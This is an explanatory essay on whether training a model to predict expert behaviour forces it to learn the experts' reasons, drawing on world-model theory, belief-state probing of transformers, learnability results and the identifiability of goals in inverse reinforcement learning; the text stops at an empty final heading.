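# Does Predicting Experts at Scale Force a Model to Learn Why They Act?

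## The claim that predicting experts requires understanding them

In next-step prediction, engineers train a computer model by feeding it a recorded sequence and adjusting it until it gives high probability to whatever came next. The sequence might be the words of a web page, the moves of a chess game or the turns a taxi driver took. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series begin their training this way. Much of the recorded material is the work of experts, and a model that predicts it well can play passable chess or write a plausible prescription. Some researchers hold that no person or machine could predict an expert accurately without understanding the reasons for the expert's choices. Others hold that simple rules of thumb will predict just as well until conditions change.

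### How next-step prediction works

A sequence model turns a sequence so far into probabilities for what comes next. Today it is usually a transformer, a design of neural network that can draw on any earlier part of the sequence. In text the steps are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of three tokens, where the model's output is (0.01, 0.1, 0.89): the first token is very unlikely to come next and the third very likely. Training compares this output with the token that the record actually holds. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is

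loss = −log₂ (probability the model gave to the true next step).

The loss is about 0.17 bits if the third token comes next and 6.6 bits if the first one does. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and training repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers, as *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) points out. Engineers then measure the average loss on sequences they kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well just by memorizing its training data. That loss falls in an almost law-like way with more parameters, data and computing power, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes, which is why the argument is so often about scale.

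The lowest loss a predictor can reach depends on what it knows. *AI and humanity's long conversation* asks the reader to fill in a blank in a geometry proof. A mathematician can tell from the surrounding paragraph that the missing symbol names a point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point it is.

Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, trains a system to predict the next step in a record of what a demonstrator did. The system then acts by taking the steps it predicts. For example, a chess model can learn from master games and then play the moves it predicts. Its training never rewarded it for winning, so whatever it learned about chess, it learned because it helped predict a master's next move.

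### Sutskever's version

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a strong version of this claim in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that anyone who can predict the next token well must "understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what in the world creates them. Because people's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, a good enough predictor could deduce those too.

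Sutskever's example comes from a talk with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, transcribed in Alan D. Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces, "The criminal's name is", and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that predicting that word better and better requires more and more understanding of the book.

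The example is persuasive, but a reader can do much better than chance without solving the crime. With ten equally likely suspects, a blind guess has a loss of 3.3 bits. Suppose a reader ignores every clue and knows only how such novels usually go (the first person the police arrest rarely did it, and neither did anyone who has barely appeared). If that raises the probability they give the right name to 30 percent, the loss drops to 1.7 bits. Nearly half of the possible gain then comes from knowing the genre, and only the rest requires working out who did it.

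Sutskever could also cite an experiment from before the first GPT, in which OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked the review's sentiment. The result fits his claim, because a customer's opinion is one cause of what the customer writes, but it is a shallow cause. Favourable words cluster together, so the network could follow sentiment by keeping something close to a running count of them, without representing a customer at all. Sutskever was more careful about reasoning than about understanding. He told Patel that he believed prediction accuracy and reasoning ability were linked, but called the link complicated.

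### The argument in premises

The fullest early statement of the argument is older. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, defends what he calls the pretraining thesis, on which nothing short of true understanding suffices for ideal prediction of human text. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. There are too many possible cases for a model to memorise.
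2. The cheapest way to predict unseen cases is to represent what produced them.
3. Training finds that way.
4. So a model that predicts unseen cases very well has learned what produced them.

The point about memory is the safest. A chess player in the middle of a game has around thirty legal moves, so ten half-moves allow about 600 trillion continuations, and no archive of games covers more than a tiny fraction of them. The point fails only where unseen cases closely resemble ones the model has already seen. Chess openings often repeat for a dozen moves, and most prescriptions are for common complaints. A model can achieve an excellent average loss on such material while handling the rare cases badly.

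Whether a model has to understand experts depends much more on which way of predicting them takes the least network capacity. Gwern's example is addition. A network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general algorithm for adding would take up, so early in training a lookup table works better. But internet text contains far too many sums for any table, which would either get sums wrong or grow too large. In the end, the simplest model of arithmetic that predicts the data "just is arithmetic". Addition suits this argument unusually well, though, because its true rule is short and exact. The process behind a doctor's decision is long and untidy, and a short approximation to it may predict the decision nearly as well.

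Such an approximation is a heuristic, a rule that predicts well in familiar cases without representing what produces the behaviour. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two that researchers found in BERT, a Google language model. One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied on how many words the sentences shared, and its accuracy dropped to well below chance on sentence pairs built to make this rule misleading. The other task was to pick out the assumption behind an argument. Niven and Kao added copies of the test items with one piece negated, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. Both tests are examples of distribution shift, in which the cases a model meets differ from those it was trained on. The failures show that a model can achieve high accuracy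 on held-out data with a heuristic. They do not show that a large next-step predictor works the same way, because BERT is small by present standards and had received extra training on these particular tasks.

A world model, the opposite of a heuristic in this debate, is an internal representation of the situation and its rules that the model actually uses to produce its outputs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, where the world is a real living room, the input is the camera image, and the output is the motor commands. The network has a world model if it computes the commands by way of something like the robot's position on a floor plan, and if that position is enough to determine them. The definition also includes checks that the representation is not a trivial by-product of the data or the task.

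*CausalNTP* (2026) studies whether ordinary training favours causes over other useful context, using synthetic data with known causal relationships. Larger models and more data encouraged the predictor to drop unrelated context. The paper proposes a modified training objective to make the predictor rely only on the direct causes of the next token. It does not test the effect of scale on natural language, so the second premise remains unresolved for real text.

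Training may not lead a model to represent the causes of experts' actions, even if that would be the most efficient way to predict them. Gwern concedes that "neural nets are lazy": the parts of a model that memorise or rely on surface features learn fastest. His figures show that the last stretch of understanding reduces loss very little. A predictor with no knowledge of text needs 8 bits per character. Letter frequencies reduce that to about 5 and spelling to between 3 and 4. At about 2, the sentences start to make sense, and humans manage roughly 0.7. Learning that Janelle is a "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and errors such as forgetting that someone in the story has died add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Predicting the murderer's name in a novel of 500,000 characters saves 3.3 bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per character.

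Gwern replies that once a model has learned everything easy, it can only improve on the hard cases. This holds if there is enough data and training, and if the network can represent the solution. *larger language models may disappoint you* objects that a result that holds in the limit is not enough without some idea of when a real model gets close. Sutskever himself said in a later interview, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

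### Four things behind one action

"What produced" an expert's action can mean at least four things, and the argument can succeed for one meaning and fail for another. Suppose that in a chess endgame, White moves a rook from d1 to a1, behind White's own passed pawn on a5 (a pawn is passed when no enemy pawn can block or capture it on its way to promotion). Suppose also that a psychiatrist prescribes lithium to a patient with bipolar disorder.

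| Underlying cause | The rook move | The prescription |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Where every piece stands, and whose turn it is | The patient's past episodes, kidney function and other medicines |
| The rules by which situations change | How rooks and pawns move; a pawn on the last rank can become a queen | The kidneys clear lithium, so dehydration can raise its level in the blood |
| The expert's reasoning and goals | The player wants to win and recalls the maxim that rooks belong behind passed pawns | The psychiatrist weighs another manic episode against the risk of poisoning |
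| The grounds on which the practice works | As the pawn advances, the rook behind it gains squares and an enemy rook in front loses them | Whatever lithium does in the brain that steadies mood |

A model may track the situation without having learned the rules. It could accurately represent which squares on the board hold pieces and still assign some probability to illegal moves in unusual positions. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) draws the same distinction for planning, which needs both a representation of states and a model of how states evolve.

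A person can know the rules without knowing how an expert reasons. The rules of chess allow White a couple of dozen moves in this position, but they don't determine which one a strong player would choose. Similarly, a reader could master a pharmacology textbook's explanation of how the body handles lithium and still not know which patients this psychiatrist would rather start on something else.

The difference between an expert's reasoning and the grounds for a decision is clearest in medicine. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades because their patients improved, and researchers are still studying how it works. A model that perfectly reproduced a psychiatrist's thinking could predict that lithium helps but explain why no better than the psychiatrist can. The chess player who moves the rook because of a maxim likewise doesn't know why the move works. Conversely, a chess engine that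 searches many moves ahead may find the winning rook move and still predict human moves poorly, because humans miss winning moves.

Sutskever's phrase "underlying reality" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. If masters always play the rook move when a certain pattern of pieces appears, a predictor needs only the pattern. It needs the player's reasons only if they sometimes lead to a different move when the same pattern appears.

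### When predicting is harder than doing

Some writers think the argument above doesn't go far enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person can demand more ability than being that person. His clearest example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the two primes. The writer of the page picked the primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which is vastly harder for large primes. He adds that a writer can spend days on a text that the model must predict in a fixed number of computing steps per token. He also gives the example of an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes and can play them on stage without being prone to them herself.

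*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 essay from the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a medical version of the argument. Doctors record cases of a disease they do not understand, such as a patient who farms bats, has a cough and later spikes a fever. The doctors only write down what happened, but a model predicting their notes has to anticipate the fever. Word association helps, since "cough" and "fever" often appear together, but the essay argues that past some level of accuracy the model must build a theory of the disease.

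Yudkowsky summarized his argument as saying that GPTs are training on a task harder than being an actual human, which he called a "naked mathematical truth". Commenters objected that the difficulty depends on how well the model must predict, since predicting text slightly better than chance is much easier than being a person. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that the task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, as do chess and computing the digits of pi. He is right about that, so training on human text need not cap a model at human level. But this does not show how capable a particular model has become, and he grants in the post that GPT will not factor large numbers. His title also goes further than his argument, because the training task does not settle what kind of system it produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* discusses that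 distinction at length.

These examples also count against the premise about efficiency. If a list gives the two primes before their product, the predictor only has to multiply. The same process produced the numbers in both lists, but predicting them takes different computations. In the case histories, a successful predictor learns about the disease but could skip the doctors' thinking entirely. Yudkowsky similarly concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. Predicting an expert well may therefore require a great deal of knowledge without requiring the expert's own reasoning.

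*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a companion page to the book he wrote with Nate Soares, is less cautious. It says a model must predict a physics professor's silent thoughts to predict the professor's novel answer to a student. But the model might instead solve the physics problem another way and arrive at the same answer.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller reject the argument because they think a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text there is. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the intent a speaker uses it to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. Because intents concern things outside language, they argue, the model has access to only one side of this relation, the observable form of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.

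In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience of building one. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it sends the kind of praise B used to offer. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

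The story combines a claim about reference with one about behaviour. The first is that the octopus, shown a coconut and a mango, could not tell which was which. The second is that its replies will eventually diverge from B's. This second claim is a testable prediction, and it is much less secure because plenty of text describes coconuts, ropes and bears in relation to one another. Sutskever told Huang that models with no visual training still place red closer to orange than to blue, because information about the visible world slowly leaks into text. Bender and Koller can answer that similarity is only a weak reflection of meaning. But such relations may be most of what the octopus needs to predict B's advice about sticks and bears.

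Their more controlled example imagines training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They call this request unfair because nothing in the training data shows what running a program does. But they concede that real code collections include unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, so a learner that recognised the tests could conceivably learn what Java means. This is a large concession, because human text is full of passages that play a similar role for ordinary language, such as recipes with their results or case notes with their outcomes.

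The two camps agree that memorising is not enough. Bender and Koller say that an octopus working by rote would need infinitely many stored replies, because people keep finding new things to say. They infer that it will fail, while Gwern infers that it will have to stop working by rote. It is hard to tell from current chatbots which inference is right, because their makers also train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, and often train them on images.

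Board games avoid much of this difficulty. The sequence of moves in a chess game completely determines the position, and the rules refer to nothing outside the game, so a model that has seen only moves isn't missing anything they refer to. Researchers can also train such a model on moves alone. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites one of these models, Othello-GPT, as evidence that representations of a world can emerge from next-token prediction. The lithium prescription is different because the drug's effects occur in the patient, and a model trained on the psychiatrist's notes can learn about them only to the extent that someone wrote down what happened afterward.

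## What exact prediction mathematically requires

In chess, the position of the pieces determines which moves are legal, but a model trained only on moves is never given the position. In the late 1950s, mathematicians settled a version of the question of whether a perfect predictor would have to infer the position from the moves.

### Recovering states from sequences

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a table of transitions. It begins in a start state, reads symbols one at a time, and looks up each next state in the table. An invalid symbol sends it to a reject state that it can never leave. The sequences that avoid the reject state make up the automaton's language. Chess fits this description, although its automaton is enormous. The symbols are moves, a state is a position together with facts such as whose turn it is, and the language is the set of legal move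 sequences.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem shows how to find the states from the language alone. It treats two histories as equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. For example, White can bring out both knights in either order, and if Black's replies are the same, the two histories allow the same games from then on. Now suppose White's king steps forward and back in one game, and White's queen does so in another. The pieces may end up on identical squares, but a king that has moved can never castle. Some continuation that includes castling is therefore legal only in the second game, so the two histories belong to different classes. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a language if and only if the language's histories fall into a finite number of these classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

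Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, connect this idea to next-step prediction. Write m(a | s) for the probability that a model gives to symbol a after history s. The model achieves exact next-step prediction if, for every valid history s and every symbol a,

m(a | s) > 0 exactly when a is a valid next step after s.

The model recovers the automaton if, after every valid history, it can generate exactly the continuations that the automaton accepts. Their Proposition 2.3 is that this is equivalent to the model allowing exactly the valid next moves after every valid history. A single move is a continuation, so a model with the right continuations must have the right next moves. Conversely, the automaton accepts a sequence exactly when every step is valid, and the model can generate it exactly when every step has positive probability.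 So if the model and the automaton allow the same moves at each step, they also allow the same sequences.

This supports the argument that prediction requires a world model, but a model "recovers" chess in this sense if its outputs allow exactly the legal games, whatever happens inside it. The proposition also covers only which moves are possible, not how likely they are. A strong player would never consider most legal moves, so a model that predicted the player perfectly would give those moves zero probability. It would recover the games this player might play rather than all legal games. No ordinary transformer meets the condition literally, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed if its probability is above a small threshold.

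### Predictive states

The classes of histories have to reflect probabilities to describe an expert. James Crutchfield and Karl Young defined such classes in 1989 and called them causal states, though this report calls them predictive states. Two histories belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* traces the idea to Nerode's classes. Predictive states take into account how likely each future is, whereas the classes in the Myhill-Nerode theorem depend only on which futures can follow a history.

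Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that an optimal predictor has to distinguish between different predictive states. A predictor that merges histories from two states can give only one forecast for both, and its best forecast is a weighted average of the two states' forecasts. But the uncertainty of an average of two different forecasts is always greater than the average of their uncertainties, so the predictor's loss increases. It can misplace histories without increasing its loss only if they have zero probability.

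The proof allows a predictor to make more distinctions than it needs. A predictor that kept every history separate would be just as accurate, because a complete history contains everything its predictive state does. Shalizi and Crutchfield also showed that no equally accurate set of classes requires less memory than predictive states, and that any set requiring the same amount is essentially identical to them. So exact prediction requires a model to separate histories that lead to different futures, but only limited memory favors grouping equivalent histories together.

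In real chess games, a predictive state contains more than the position. If the moves so far suggest a cautious player, the odds of the next move change, and an optimal predictor must account for that. Shalizi and Crutchfield call such a state a "causal state", but they say they use causation in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. Two players who play the same way for quite different reasons would share a predictive state.

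### How much the state is worth

A simple source of 0s and 1s shows how strongly training pushes a model to learn a state. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, it is always 1. The source has two predictive states, one for histories ending in 1 and one for histories ending in 0.

In the long run, two thirds of the symbols are 1s. A predictor that tracks the state faces a coin toss after each 1, which costs one bit, and is certain after each 0, which costs nothing. Its average loss is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits per step. A predictor that ignores the state can do no better than always give 1 a probability of two thirds. Its loss is

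−(2/3) log₂ (2/3) − (1/3) log₂ (1/3) = 0.918 bits per step.

The gap of about 0.25 bits is the training pressure to learn the state. It shrinks quickly as 0s become rarer. The table below varies only the chance of a 0 after a 1, and a 0 is still always followed by a 1.

| Chance of a 0 after a 1 | Loss when tracking the state | Loss when ignoring it | Gap in bits per step | Symbols needed for one bit of evidence |
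|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.426 | 0.439 | 0.013 | 76 |
| 1% | 0.0800 | 0.0801 | 0.00014 | 7,000 |

The gap falls much faster than the frequency of 0s. In the last row, the state matters about once in a hundred steps, and even then, knowing that another 0 can't follow improves the prediction only slightly, because a 0 was already unlikely. An exact predictor still has to learn the rule, but ignoring it adds only about 0.2 percent to the loss, and a model might easily reduce the loss by that much by learning something else.

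### Why nearly exact predictions prove little

Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how much nearly exact prediction can differ from exact prediction. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows. They play until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is valid if its column still has room, and the state is the number of discs in each column.

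A model that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board, but its next move is always valid unless a column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 percent, of states. The model would therefore score almost perfectly on a test that counted valid next moves. If the players choose columns uniformly at random, its loss also equals an optimal predictor's until a column fills up.

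Proposition 2.3 still holds, because this guesser is wrong whenever a column is full. But a model can fall only slightly short of perfect next-step prediction and have no world model at all, because two different states can allow the same moves for a long time. Vafa and colleagues give a pair of boards where a sequence of only four moves is valid on one but not the other, yet about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are valid on both.

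They therefore propose two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. The uniform guesser treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly but identifies none of the continuations that the distinction test looks for. The same tests later found serious errors in models of New York taxi routes, even though the next turns those models predicted were nearly always valid.

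### Looking for belief states inside transformers

The theorems don't determine how a transformer must work inside. A recurrent network carries a fixed set of numbers between steps, so anything it will need later has to be in those numbers, whereas a transformer can look back at the whole sequence at each step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. They quote Sutskever's claim about "underlying reality" as a natural but informal intuition and test a precise version of it.

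They generated their training data with hidden Markov models, which are sources that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is maintain a belief state, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. After each token x, Bayes' rule turns the old list η into a new one:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

For each pair of hidden states, the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that a source in the first state emits x and moves to the second. Multiplying the current belief η by T⁽ˣ⁾ and dividing by η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**, the total probability of x, gives an updated belief whose entries add up to one. Histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for all futures, so a belief state contains all the information needed for prediction.

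One of the sources Shai and colleagues studied, Mess3, has three hidden states, each of which emits a different one of three letters about 77 percent of the time. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that arise from all possible sequences form a fractal. They trained a four-layer transformer on the letters alone, then looked for this fractal in its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linear regression found a flat, two-dimensional slice of the activations that closely matched the fractal, with an average squared error of about 0.0004. The match persisted when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing between sequences and beliefs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression had not forced the activations into the desired shape.

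The Mess3 result doesn't show whether the model was storing more than its forecast of the next letter, because different beliefs about that source also give different next-letter probabilities. The paper's second source repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The next symbol is a coin toss before either random bit, but the symbols after it depend on the place in the cycle. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-step forecast. Distances between the model's internal representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-step forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31).

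This is good evidence that next-step training can produce a representation of the further future. It is weaker than the Mess3 result in one respect, because the pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers, which gave the regression several times as many inputs. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the task perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear form, so exact prediction does not require it.

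The 2024 experiments also did not test whether the model used its belief states to update its predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes and tests an explanation of how attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, changes the ideal belief updates. The structure inside a model can therefore reflect the network's design as well as the source it predicts.

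When a source is large, a single belief about all of it may need more dimensions than a network has. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent sources and gave the transformer one token at each step, from a vocabulary of 432 that hid the five parts. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, where a joint representation would have needed 135 to account for as much. Networks wide enough for the joint version also kept the parts separate.

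The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which linked the beliefs in ways that separate representations can't capture. The transformers still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and with heavier noise they later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. This supports the claim that training finds the structure of a source, since the model found five parts that weren't apparent from the tokens. But it also means that training can produce a convenient approximation first, which the model moves beyond only because of the remaining loss. Unlike the 2024 experiment with random bits, this one can't show that the model stored more than next-step forecasts, because each part's belief corresponded exactly to its forecast.

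Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied the case closest to predicting people. They linked two small automata, which they call agents, so that each one's actions became the other's input, and trained a transformer on the record of both. A linear probe, a simple model that reads a chosen fact from the network's activations (its internal numbers), recovered the beliefs about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). To test whether the transformer used these beliefs, they edited its activations, replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence and leaving the other unchanged. The predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new combination, so the transformer was using the beliefs. The method didn't work for every source they tried.

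They also hid one agent's actions from the record. The ideal predictor then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because it could no longer represent its beliefs about the two agents separately. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95 percent of the transformer's variation rose from 16 to 27 on average. Records of expertise often have such gaps. A psychiatrist's prescriptions without the patient's replies may be harder to predict than the full conversation, and the best predictor of them may not represent the two people separately.

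All of these experiments used small networks and artificial sources whose true belief states the researchers could calculate. The "agents" had a few states each and nothing resembling a reason or a goal. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint record of two streams can be described as two agents in feedback, so finding two agents in a model doesn't establish that two agents produced the data. Shai and colleagues suggest that positions in board games play the role of belief states, which would explain why a model might represent the board. They add that a realistic game has far too many positions for each to have its own dimension, so a transformer would have to compress them in a way their theory doesn't yet describe.

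### The lookup table

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that predicts perfectly without compressing what it stores. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds the conversation so far in this collection and gives the next recorded reply. It would converse as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

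A similar table for chess would list every legal move after every history. It would satisfy Proposition 2.3 and pass both tests that Vafa and colleagues propose, because its outputs would be correct after every history. It would also be an optimal predictor in Shalizi and Crutchfield's sense, even though it merges no histories. The mathematics of exact prediction therefore can't rule out such a table.

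The usual reply is that the table could not exist. After ten half-moves, the possible continuations already outnumber the games in any archive. After forty moves by each side, there are about 10¹¹⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The chess models trained for *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) have 86 million parameters. Block knew that his machine was physically impossible, but it only had to be logically possible to show that behaviour doesn't define intelligence.

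The number of possible games rules out a complete lookup table in a trained model, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. The uniform guesser in cumulative Connect-4 stores nothing, yet it makes valid moves in 99.3 percent of states. Such a heuristic can be much smaller than either a lookup table or a world model.

### Learning the rules from examples

Even a learner with unlimited memory has a further difficulty, because a record of expert play contains only the moves experts made, with no list of illegal ones. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a learner in this position, which sees one valid sequence after another and must eventually settle on the correct language. Balogh and Jelasity cite his result as showing that no general method can learn from samples to generate every valid sequence and no invalid ones, even for languages that a finite automaton can describe.

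Suppose, for example, that every valid sequence consists only of the letter a, and the hidden rule either sets a maximum length or allows any length. The learner has seen sequences of up to five letters. If it guesses that any length is allowed and the maximum is really five, no later example will contradict it. If it always guesses that the longest sequence so far is the maximum, it will never be right when there is no maximum. Gold proved that no strategy works for every such rule when the examples can arrive in any order. Random sampling makes the problem easier, because the long absence of a sequence is then evidence against it.

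In principle, Gold's result doesn't apply to chess if games have a maximum length, because the number of possible games is then finite. A learner that accepted exactly the games it had seen would eventually be right, but only after seeing every possible game. The practical limit is coverage, or how much of the space of possible situations appears in the training data. Expert games are a poor guide to which moves are legal, because they leave out legal moves that no expert would make as well as illegal ones.

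Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also co-wrote Vafa's paper, showed in 2024 that a learner can achieve an easier goal, which is to produce new valid sequences without having to identify the language. If the language is infinite and belongs to a list of candidates, some method will eventually stop making mistakes. It can do this by keeping to a part of the language where it is safe and never producing the rest. A chess model could likewise obey the rules in every game without ever castling, since a player who can castle always has another legal king move.

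## What behaviour leaves undetermined about its causes

Two different causes can produce exactly the same behaviour. A model can then predict that behaviour perfectly without learning which cause produced it, however much data it is trained on. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data single out one explanation among the candidates. A chess model that never castles has a different problem, because it is missing a rule that more data could in principle supply.

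### Goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published some of the first algorithms for it in 2000, pointed out that any behaviour fits many goals. It even fits having no goal, because if every outcome is worth nothing to the agent, all ways of acting are equally good.

Ng and Russell took for granted that the agent pursues its goal well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a decision procedure p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. Someone who has watched everything the agent does knows only that

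p(R) = the observed behaviour.

For any reward function, some decision procedure would produce the observed behaviour. A chess master who seems to want to win, and to pick the best moves for winning, would make exactly the same moves if she wanted to lose and always picked the worst moves for losing. A rational player with goal R behaves just like an anti-rational player with goal −R, because maximising R is the same as minimising −R. The chess master might also want nothing and play by reflex.

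Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer work out what the master wants, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program. Any goal and procedure that together produce the master's moves amount to a program for those moves, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. A few extra lines turn that shortest program into a player who wants nothing and acts by reflex. This absurd explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the realistic explanation that the master wants to win and sometimes blunders.

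Part of this ambiguity is harmless for next-step prediction. The rational player and her anti-rational double would make the same move in every position and under any change of rules, so a model could never make a wrong prediction by confusing them. They may differ only in how we describe them. Confusing the rational player with one who acts by reflex is a more serious problem. We can't tell those two apart from a record of ordinary chess, but they would play differently if the rules changed so that the checkmated side won. A player who wanted to win would start exposing her own king, while one acting by reflex would play as before.

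People rarely have trouble inferring goals from behaviour, because they assume that others are roughly like themselves. A language model could learn the same assumption from text in which people describe each other's goals. But the assumption can't come from the behaviour it is used to explain. Even a master's statement that she wants to win doesn't settle what her goal is, because speaking is behaviour too.

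Even an observer who knows that the agent is rational can't recover its goal completely. Joar Skalse and colleagues later catalogued changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same. Suppose a chess player gains nine points of satisfaction whenever she gets a new queen and loses nine for each of her queens that leaves the board or is still there when the game ends. These gains and losses add up to the same total in every game, so they never affect which move is best. Skalse and Alessandro Abate also studied how far an agent's decision procedure can differ from the one an observer assumes before the observer infers the wrong goal.

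Some ambiguities disappear when conditions change. A taxi driver who always takes the bridge that is both the fastest and the cheapest route may be trying to save time or money. If a new toll made another route cheaper, we could tell which by seeing whether the driver switched.

### A clinician with an unrecorded reason

Suppose a clinician treats 80 percent of patients who have a tremor and 10 percent of the rest. Half of her patients have a tremor, but nobody records it. A model trained on her records can do no better than give each patient a 45 percent chance of treatment (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1). Its loss is 0.99 bits per patient, barely below the 1 bit for a coin toss, and a larger model or records of more patients wouldn't reduce it. If the records included tremor, the loss would be 0.60 bits.

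The clinician then moves to a clinic where only 10 percent of patients show the sign. She reasons exactly as before, but now she treats 17 percent of patients (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). The model still predicts 45 percent. Its average loss drops to 0.91 bits because it always gives "no treatment" a slightly higher probability than treatment, and "no treatment" is now correct more often. Someone who watched only the average loss might think the model had improved, but a predictor that knew the new rate would have a loss of 0.66 bits.

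Telling the model how many patients show the sign at the new clinic would not fix this, because many different clinicians could have produced the original records, and they would behave very differently after the move.

| Clinician | Treats with the sign | Treats without it | Rate where half show it | Rate where 10% show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real one | 80% | 10% | 45% | 17% |
| Treats only patients with the sign | 90% | 0% | 45% | 9% |
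| Ignores the sign | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Treats only patients without the sign | 0% | 90% | 45% | 81% |

The records are consistent with any rate from 9 to 81 percent at the new clinic. Real records usually contain traces of what the clinician saw, such as a referral to a neurologist, and a good model would use them, so the example applies only to the part of her reasoning that leaves no trace. This problem differs from causal confusion, in which the right variable is in the data but the model relies on the wrong one.

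### When a model mistakes its own choices for evidence

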